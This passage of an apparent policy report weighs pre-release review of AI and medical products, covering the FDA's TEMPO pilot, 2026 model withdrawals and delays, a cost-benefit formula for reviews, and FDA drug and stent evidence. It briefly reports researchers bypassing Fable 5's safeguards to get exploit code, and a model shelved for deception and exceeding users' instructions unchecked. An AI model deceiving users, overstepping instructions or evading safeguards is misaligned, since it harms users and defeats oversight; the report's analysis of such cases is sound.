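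The best public evidence for this design comes from a randomized study in *Nature Medicine* by Rollwage and colleagues. According to Innolitics, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians then graded the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

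The study measured how well the sessions followed good practice, not whether anyone's depression improved. The volunteers had problems such as worry or low mood and did not report being at risk of harming themselves. The detector for suicidal or abusive messages scored 0.69 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The score alone does not show how many dangerous messages the detector missed, but it suggests that the human supervisors matter.

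The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Innolitics goes further, inferring from Limbic's admission to the pilot that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put the product on the market.

The pilot cannot answer that question yet. The FDA announced the first participant on July 22, 2026, so reports every six months would begin in early 2027. They may also be hard to interpret, because the FDA's list of suggested information does not mention a comparison group. If 50 of 100 depressed patients improve, the therapy looks successful, but perhaps 45 of them would have improved without it.

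The exclusions also limit what can be learned from the pilot. Limbic does not accept people with suicidal thoughts, and MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is also unsuitable for them. This protects patients, but the people in most danger can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody is studying in this way. The pilot's safety rule has a similar effect, because TEMPO takes products with little potential for serious harm, whereas the two-stage rule would use trials for products whose expected harms are too large for immediate release.

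### Trials in Utah and Britain

Utah's AI office can relax state rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial. In January 2026 it announced one with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that the FDA has not intervened, largely because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

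Having doctors check 250 renewals takes little effort and can find common mistakes, but it will often miss a rare one. If the system made a dangerous error in one renewal out of every 1,000, the doctors would have about a 78 percent chance of seeing none. Utah would then need to keep checking some renewals after the system began to work alone.

Britain's medicines regulator started its AI Airlock in 2024. Companies work with the regulator and the National Health Service to test difficult products and learn what evidence to collect, such as how to detect invented statements in AI-written medical reports. This may shorten a later review, but participating companies must still follow the normal rules for selling a device. Unlike TEMPO and the Utah trial, the Airlock does not give patients early access to a product.

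### Objections to provisional release

TEMPO has a weaker legal basis than an approval would have. Congress requires authorization for many devices, and the FDA is promising not to enforce that requirement. The Supreme Court held in 1985, in a case about the FDA, that courts should generally leave such decisions to the agency. But in 2019 a federal court in Maryland struck down an FDA policy that had let e-cigarettes stay on sale for years without the review that Congress required.

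TEMPO is much smaller than the e-cigarette policy, and its participants are supposed to apply for authorization, so it would probably be easier to defend. A fixed application deadline would help, but the FDA plans to discuss the timing with each company. Congress could remove the doubt by creating a provisional license. Without one, a participant depends on a promise that a later administration could withdraw. The promise does not stop an injured patient from suing, which at least preserves the liability that the 2023 model relies on.

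Competitors have a different complaint, because a company in the pilot can earn Medicare payments and collect evidence while a rival with a similar product waits for authorization. A company that has already paid for authorization may feel even more unfairly treated. The FDA says it wants a broad range of manufacturers, but it has only about ten places in each area, so it will have to turn away some suitable ones. Admitting every product that meets published criteria would be fairer but would give the agency more products to supervise.

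Easier rules for certain kinds of companies raise the same problem. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical images. The proposal would have made it easier for large developers to put AI devices on the market, according to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026).

Withdrawing a product is also much harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that withdrawal has no downsides. Suppose a therapy product shows poor results after a year. Some patients will believe that it helped them, and a few may be right. Ending their treatment suddenly could harm them, and officials who expect protests may leave a mediocre product on the market. The FDA's published terms limit the number of manufacturers but not the number of patients, so a popular product could become difficult to remove before the evidence is complete.

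A regulator can prepare for this by capping enrollment and requiring a plan for patients' care if the trial ends. Limbic's patients already have clinicians who can take over, but someone who relies on a chatbot at home may have nobody to turn to when the service ends.

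## How long AI reviews take and how to weigh the delay

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Two weeks later, OpenAI kept a new model from the general public at the government's request. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Since then, companies have held models back for longer on their own initiative, and OpenAI has kept a health service out of Europe for even longer.

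### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to anyone, while only a small group of trusted organizations received Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order on the afternoon of June 12 barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

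Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after the public had used it for three days and then lost access for 19. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the June 26 approval covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies.

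The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that other models, including weaker ones already on sale, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders can check it by running the other models. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

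Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Some users therefore still got worse service after the 19 days.

Testing before release had not prevented any of this. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations together had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing might be necessary but calls the new arrangement "arbitrary" because officials acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic objected to the order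 on similar grounds.

This criticism is relevant to how much harm a delay does, as well as to fairness. A hospital can plan around a model's release if it knows the model will arrive in 30 days, but if it has just moved its work to a model and loses access on a Friday evening, without knowing when the model will return, it has to rebuild that work on something else.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

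On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked for the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI proposed customers, and officials gave feedback on the names (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited release.

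OpenAI complied but objected. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wider launch, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. No law had required OpenAI to wait, so the denial seems correct as a statement of legal authority, but the public still waited 13 days.

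During those 13 days, OpenAI continued testing with outside experts and used the preview to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. These purposes might have justified a short preview even without the government's request. However, the Center for American Progress quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company had been planning an open launch, so the request probably caused most of the delay.

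### Delays that companies chose

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to improve most at handling tasks without human help. Exceeding instructions is most dangerous in such tasks because nobody is watching each step.

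Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would spend six more weeks strengthening safeguards on its newest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Without this work, criminals would be more likely to misuse the model, and the model would be more likely to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Anthropic is also limiting its employees' use of the model and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

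Both companies waited longer than the government had made them wait in June. They were responding to problems they had already found, so their delays don't show that 13 or 19 days was too short. A government that reviews every new model will spend most of its time on models without a serious defect.

Their decisions weaken the claim that commercial pressure always wins. Amodei called such delays costly, and OpenAI gave up a product weeks before its planned launch. But outsiders hear only about the delays that companies announce, not about cases where a company found a similar problem and released the model anyway.

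### ChatGPT Health outside the United States

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 with a small group of early users. It excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that local regulations there require additional compliance measures.

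OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the service became generally available to American users on July 23. It lets them connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that the chatbot can use their test results to answer questions. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* reported at the time that the service was still unavailable in the EU, Switzerland and Britain. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, still lists only users in the United States as eligible. By early December, Europeans had waited more than four months since the American launch and still had no release date.

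European regulation is probably only part of the reason. The help page also leaves out countries such as Canada and Japan, which were not excluded in January. OpenAI may have wanted to start with one country's medical records systems, or may expect to earn more from American users. Most Americans also had to wait more than six months after OpenAI introduced the service before they could use it.

Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health, but they can't connect it to their medical records. They also miss some privacy protections, because OpenAI keeps conversations in the health service separate from other chats and does not use them to train its main models. If privacy rules are keeping the service out of Europe, they may leave some Europeans discussing their illnesses in a less protected part of the same product. But those rules may also prevent companies from misusing medical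 records, which would be a benefit, though one that is harder to see.

The interruptions and delays compare like this:

| Service | Who decided | Length of the wait | What users still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | US government, after release | 19 days | Anthropic's older models |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Cancelled | GPT-6 Astra |
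| Anthropic's newest model | Anthropic | Six weeks or more | Anthropic's earlier models |
| ChatGPT Health in Europe | OpenAI, apparently because of local rules | Over four months and continuing | Ordinary ChatGPT |

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

These dates don't measure how much people lost by waiting. The best natural experiment on that began on April 1, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied what happened to programmers during the ban.

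The researchers used timestamped public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change over the same days among users in neighboring countries without a ban. If both groups had slowed down before Easter, for example, the comparison would remove that effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a programmer published a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organization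 on their profile, and their total activity did not change significantly. The researchers found no significant effect over the next three business days in the study.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make users appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9 percent that week. The 2023 paper suggests that programmers lost time setting up these workarounds and then went back to normal.

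Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. This time they found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days. Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). But less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

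One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting beginners' time. The paper cites a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider that the chatbot may have distracted them. Either way, people can lose a service they like and do better for a few days without it. The same could happen with medical advice if patients trust answers they cannot check.

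The study is weak evidence of how much a similar ban would hurt now. Today's models write much better code, and many more people rely on them for work. Other AI tools, including GitHub's own programming assistant, also remained available in Italy, so the programmers never lost all access to AI. And the study measured the loss of a familiar tool, whereas a review before release delays one that people don't yet rely on. Its finding about workarounds probably applies more widely. If people can easily reach an unreviewed service through another country, a review does them less harm but also protects them less.

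### When a review is worth the delay

Suppose a government can either review a new service or let its developer release it immediately. The review is worthwhile when

p × s × H > B × T + C

The letters stand for:

- p, the chance that the service has a serious defect
- s, the chance that the review finds the defect and the developer fixes it
- H, the harm the defect would do before someone corrected it in use
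- B, the daily benefit of the new service over what users already have
- T, the number of days the review adds before release
- C, the cost of the testing

The left side is the harm the review is expected to prevent. The right side is the benefit users lose by waiting, plus the cost of testing. H includes only the harm done before the defect is fixed, because a developer that releases the service immediately may still find and fix it later.

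Suppose a new health chatbot would give a million people a day 50 cents' worth of benefit each, so B is $500,000. The chatbot has a 5 percent chance of having a serious defect, the review has a 40 percent chance of finding and fixing one, and the testing is free. All these numbers are invented. The review can be expected to prevent 2 percent of H (5 percent times 40 percent). A 30-day review loses $15 million of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than $750 million ($15 million divided by 0.02).

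Here is the same calculation for reviews of three lengths, with a second column for a review that has only a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing the defect:

| Days added | Benefit lost | H must exceed, if s is 40% | H must exceed, if s is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $7 million | $350 million | $1.4 billion |
| 30 | $15 million | $750 million | $3 billion |
| 300 | $150 million | $7.5 billion | $30 billion |

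GPT-5.6's limited release lasted about 14 days, and Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for voluntary testing. The 300-day row represents a slow approval process. A bad test weakens the case for review much as a slow one does. Cutting s from 40 percent to 10 percent raises the required harm fourfold, the same increase as lengthening the review from 30 days to 120.

Whether $750 million is a lot depends on how quickly someone would notice the defect. At $10 million per death, it equals 75 deaths. Suppose the defect would cause one death a day. If the developer found and fixed it a week after release, H would be $70 million, and even a three-day review would not be worthwhile. If nobody noticed for six months, H would be about $1.8 billion, and a 30-day review would easily be worthwhile. The case for review is stronger for a chatbot that gives medical advice than for one that writes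 code, because bad medical advice can go unnoticed for a long time, while faulty code often fails in front of the programmer.

For a developer that already knows about a defect, p, the chance of a defect, is 100 percent. A 42-day delay, as long as Anthropic's, would lose $21 million of benefit in the example. With a 40 percent chance of a fix, the delay would be worthwhile if the defect would do more than $52.5 million of harm. If the chance of a defect were only 5 percent, that threshold would be $1.05 billion. It can therefore be sensible for a company to wait six weeks over a known problem and for a government not to require the same wait of every company.

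### How long a review should last

A review can be worthwhile and still last too long. Suppose H is $1 billion, and the first 14 days of testing have a 30 percent chance of finding and fixing a defect. Another 16 days would raise the chance to 40 percent. The full 30 days prevent $20 million of expected harm and lose $15 million of benefit, so they are better than no review. But the last 16 days prevent only $5 million of harm and lose $8 million of benefit. The reviewer should stop after 14 days unless the tests so far gave reason to suspect a problem.

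One argument for deciding the length of a review as it goes along is that a fixed deadline would give every product the same time, whatever the testing finds. A reviewer who finds no problems in two weeks of testing a therapy chatbot could let it go ahead, while a reviewer who sees another chatbot encourage a patient to stop taking medication could ask for more time.

### What the calculation leaves out

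The formula assumes that a fix has no downside for users, but Fable 5's new classifier blocked some of their harmless requests. If a safeguard made the chatbot in the example 2 percent less useful, users would lose $10,000 a day. Over a 300-day product life, they would lose $3 million, a fifth of the loss from the 30-day delay. Even a quick review can therefore do lasting damage if it makes developers too cautious.

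Delay can also help when reviewers find nothing. Transformer reports that an official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government's security agencies had strengthened their defenses. Banks and hospitals can use the same time to repair their software before attackers get a more powerful tool. This is a reason to delay a model that is good at hacking, but it hardly applies to one that gives health advice, since patients can't do much to prepare for a bad answer.

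If a better model will replace a new service on a fixed date, B should be the daily benefit of the service once it is established, not in its first week. Launching later leaves the service less time with many users before it is replaced. A first-week figure can make the loss from a delay look close to zero, because a new service has few users at first.

The same value of B can represent very different losses. A benefit of $500,000 a day could mean 50 cents for each of a million people or, at $10 million per death, one death prevented every 20 days. Someone who thinks a death should count for more than any number of small conveniences will accept a long review for the first service but not for the second. The people who lose from a delay are usually not the people the review protects, so even a review that passes the test may leave some of those who had to wait worse off.

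### What users have in the meantime

B measures a new service's improvement over what people can already use, which is often much smaller than the service's full value. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so they lost only the difference between two very capable models. Anthropic's customers similarly kept access to its older models in June.

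The difference between a new model and older ones can still matter. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a programming project that Fable 5 was handling well and that older models handled much less accurately. Delay can also cost money. Terra, one of the GPT-5.6 models, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 could have saved about $5,000 a day by switching, so the 13-day wait would have cost it about $65,000, even though it had a model about as good throughout.

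B is largest for services that have no substitute. In a region with no therapists, a therapy chatbot that works well in a language existing chatbots handle badly would give people its full value rather than a small improvement. If B were $5 million a day for that chatbot, a 30-day review in the example would be worthwhile only if H exceeded $7.5 billion. For a small upgrade worth $50,000 a day, the figure would be $75 million. A government could therefore accept more risk from the therapy chatbot than from the upgrade.

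Now that general-purpose chatbots exist, fewer people have no alternative at all to a product under review. Someone waiting for the FDA to authorize an AI therapist can already talk to ChatGPT. The wait does little harm if ChatGPT helps nearly as much as the new product would, but more if ChatGPT gives bad advice that the new product would have replaced. To estimate B for a mental health service, a reviewer would therefore need to know how well both the new product and the unreviewed chatbots work.

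### Testing during development

T includes only the days a review adds. If a developer needs four more weeks to prepare a launch anyway, a government test that finishes within those weeks adds none. OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6's capabilities to the White House before Fable 5's withdrawal, and Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators such as METR and given them access similar to its employees'. These evaluators can start testing before the product is finished.

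Early test results can become outdated if the developer changes the model afterwards. A tester might approve a chatbot's answers about suicide in October, and further training in November might make them worse. But a shorter delay can be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose a 30-day test starts 25 days before a model is ready, so it adds only five days, and testing the unfinished model lowers s from 40 percent to 30 percent. In the example, H would have to exceed about $167 million to justify the delay, compared with $750 million for a more accurate test that starts when the model is finished. A short check of the final version could recover some of the lost accuracy.

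The developer also has to cooperate with the review. A large company can have its engineers work alongside government testers for weeks, but a startup building a therapy app may have only three engineers. For a startup like that, the work of cooperating could matter more than the length of the delay.

### Where the four views disagree

People who want to release AI services first and correct them afterwards expect reviews to take a long time and the benefits of earlier access to be large. They also expect quick corrections to keep the harm from defects small, which won't happen if a defect goes unnoticed for months.

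Supporters of mandatory review think H is very large for some models and that the power to refuse a product raises s. Their argument doesn't require B or T to be low. If a defect in a downloadable model could do $100 billion of harm, even the 300-day review in the example would be worthwhile at either value of s.

The disagreement over private assurance is partly about p. Supporters expect pressure from customers and insurers to keep p low. If it lowered p from 5 percent to 1 percent, the harm needed to justify a 30-day government review would rise from $750 million to $3.75 billion. T can also be zero when certification is voluntary.

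Provisional release lets some people benefit during the review. If a tenth of the chatbot's users could join a 30-day trial, the loss from delay would fall only from $15 million to $13.5 million. Watching real patients would help more if it revealed problems that test questions miss. If it raised s to 60 percent, H would have to exceed $450 million instead of $750 million, before counting any harm to the people in the trial.

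## What drug and device approval shows about delay and safety

Both sides of the debate over pre-release review cite the FDA's record. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how much harm the agency's delays cause and how much its reviews prevent. Much of this work concerns drugs, but most devices, including those with AI, reach the market on less evidence than a drug needs.

### New drugs after the 1962 law

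Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the effects of the 1962 law that made companies prove their new drugs worked. Companies introduced about 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

That fall would be good news if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for a product and what they actually pay. The method assumes that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they learn it doesn't work, so useless drugs should lose sales over time. Peltzman also used experts' ratings of drugs. He found that the benefits lost with effective drugs were much larger than the money saved on ineffective ones, and he compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

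Policy experts gave early attempts to measure overregulation of drugs an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. One good reason for doubt is that Peltzman's method treats sales as evidence that a drug works. A patient who would have recovered anyway may credit a useless pill, and so may the doctor. The drug could then sell well for years, and the method would count those sales as a benefit.

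The timing raises another doubt. Introductions of drugs without a new active ingredient, such as new combinations of old ones, had already fallen from about 352 a year in the mid-1950s to 239 a year in the four years up to 1962, which the law can't explain. But introductions of drugs with new active ingredients show no earlier decline, so the law probably explains a good part of their sudden fall.

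### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency promised in return to decide on most applications by a deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales to estimate that the earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. This upper bound assumes that the 1992 law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

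On these figures, faster review did at least two and a half times as much good as harm. But the conversion from dollars to years of life works out at $100,000 per year, and the total benefit includes $7 billion to $11 billion that went to drug companies. Patients alone gained $7 billion to $20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 years of life. The low end is only slightly more than the worst-case loss.

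The estimate of harm is also doubtful, because it relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and many side effects go unreported. Philipson and colleagues used these reports to estimate 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues instead studied patients in a large Californian health plan, comparing those who took Vioxx with those who took similar painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide.

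If 44 percent of those patients died, the death toll was between 39,000 and 62,000. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each such death meant 16.2 lost years of life. On that assumption, Vioxx alone would have caused the loss of 627,000 to 998,000 years of life, at least twice the highest estimate of the total gain to patients and companies from faster review.

Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. So it remains unclear whether the 1992 law did more good than harm. But one mistake about a very widely used product can outweigh years of gains from faster review, and a chatbot can gain users much faster than a drug can.

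### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline may also affect the quality of a decision. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

The FDA pointed out errors in their data, and Carpenter published new figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

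A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that drug approvals peaked at the FDA's review deadlines. After the FDA adopted a six-month deadline for its most important drug reviews, a drug still waiting in month six was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one still waiting in month four. By month eight, the chance had dropped to a twelfth of its month-six level. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

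Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Officials may have been rushing. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines cut short the final discussions, when officials decide what risks to warn about. But difficult applications take longer, so the drugs approved just before a deadline may have been riskier from the start. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease and for how new the drug was, which removes only some of this problem. They also accept that deadlines could do more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner.

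In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Those approved near a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had under half the rate of drugs with longer reviews. Short reviews are therefore not necessarily careless, and officials probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear. The danger seems to come from approving a product because time has run out. This is another reason not to fix the length of an AI review in advance.

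After approval, 32 percent of the drugs had a safety problem. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists 123 problems: three withdrawals, 61 black box warnings and 59 less serious safety notices. In most of these cases, the FDA changed its advice about a drug but left it on sale.

The median time from a drug's approval to its first safety problem was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). A likely reason, according to MDedge, is that most of the main trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A developer would replace an AI model several times in that time. If the model's harms appeared as slowly as a drug's, researchers might identify them only after everyone had stopped using it.

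### How much evidence to require

A reviewer who demands stronger evidence will approve fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones. Drug trials usually limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 percent, whatever disease it treats. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do patients the least expected harm. It was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average.

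An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), measures harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Wrongful approval exposes patients to the side effects of a drug that doesn't help them, a harm of 0.07 per patient for any disease. Wrongful rejection leaves patients with the disease, a harm of 0.71 per patient for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

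For a trial of a given size, their model implies that the reviewer should approve the drug if its result is at least

z = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[q × a / ((1 − q) × r)]

The letters stand for:

- z, the required result, measured in standard errors (the usual size of a chance difference between two groups of patients)
- d, the average result of a drug that works, in the same units
- q, the chance that the drug is useless
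- a, the harm per patient of a wrongful approval
- r, the harm per patient of a wrongful rejection

If the drug is as likely to work as not and the two errors are equally harmful, the second term is zero. The reviewer should then set the approval threshold halfway between the average result of a useless drug, which is zero, and that of a good one. The more harm a wrongful rejection does, the lower the threshold should be.

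Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all drugs work. Their best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, so d is about 2.83 and the formula gives a required result of about 0.6. A useless drug would reach that result by chance about 28 percent of the time. Their best trial for prostate cancer has 2,414 patients in each group, so d is 4.34 and the required result is 2.25, which a useless drug would reach by chance only 1.2 percent of the time.

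The next table shows how each limit would affect 10,000 useless drugs and 10,000 good ones, with the trial size for each disease held constant. The last column multiplies each error by its harm per patient and adds the results.

| Disease and limit | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, usual 2.5% | 250 | 1,914 | 1,376 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best 27.9% | 2,786 | 124 | 283 |
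| Prostate cancer, usual 2.5% | 250 | 86 | 22 |
| Prostate cancer, best 1.2% | 122 | 183 | 18 |

The usual limit does almost five times as much harm as the best one for pancreatic cancer, but only about a quarter more for prostate cancer. Being too strict about a deadly disease therefore does much more harm than being slightly too lenient about a milder one.

The model also counts the harm of waiting for the trial to finish. It assumes that for each additional patient per group, a good drug arrives later and prevents 0.004 percent less harm, which adds up to about 4 percent for the pancreatic cancer trial. Wrongful delay in this model therefore includes both the good drugs that never reach patients and the time patients spend waiting for the good drugs that do.

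The best limit depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in five did, the best limit for pancreatic cancer in the same trial would be about 14 percent, still far above the usual 2.5 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated when the usual limit would be right. For a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, it suits a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

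### Stents in the United States and Europe

A stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed artery. The FDA requires evidence that a heart stent is safe and effective. From 2004 to 2013, European certifiers required evidence only that it was safe and performed as intended. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses this difference to estimate how much testing is best, based on monthly stent prices and sales during those years at many hospitals in the US and Europe.

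European doctors had many more stents to choose from, but knew less about them:

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both places | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Share of stents with a published trial | 20% (stents sold only in Europe) | 85% |
| Average patients in a published trial | 280 (stents sold only in Europe) | 1,313 |

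Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the larger trials the FDA wanted. Grennan and Town compared European sales of these stents with sales of stents that had no American trial. As the trials went on, sales of the first group rose and became steadier, while sales of the second group did neither. This suggests doctors were learning from the results. The stents in American trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally unsure about both groups, so the trials are a plausible explanation for the difference.

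The economists then built a model of how doctors choose stents and used it to simulate longer European trials. Longer trials delay good products and keep some off the market, but they also help doctors avoid disappointing ones. In the simulations, patients gained most when trials before release lasted 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American patients waited an average of 10 months longer than Europeans for all stents and 17 months longer for stents coated with a drug, so the FDA's rules were close to the best policy in the model. Grennan and Town contrast this with Peltzman's conclusion about the 1962 law, though Peltzman studied a different product and period.

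Each additional six months of testing helped less than the six before. The first six months reduced doctors' average disappointment with the stents they chose by $131 per stent, the next six by $81 and the six after that by $56.

The best length also depended on the product and the tests. In the table below, the lower figure accounts for companies that stay out of the market because trials cost too much, and the higher figure is calculated as if every company enters.

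| Situation | Best additional testing for patients |
|---|---|
| Stents as they were | 16 to 17 months |
| Trials cost twice as much | 9 to 17 months |
| No earlier stents on the market | 7 to 8 months |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 1 to 5 months |
| Trials are a fifth as informative | 0 to 1 month |
| Trials are five times as informative | 10 to 12 months |

Very weak and very strong tests should both be short, because a weak test isn't worth waiting for and a strong one produces results quickly. Patients with no existing treatment should also get new products sooner, as in the pancreatic cancer example.

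Grennan and Town found almost no evidence that European hospitals learned about a stent's quality from using it. No system linked the stents to patients' later outcomes. If doctors could learn as much from use after release as from a trial, at no additional cost, the total benefit from stents would be 15 to 18 percent higher. This supports releasing products sooner, but only where somebody collects the results.

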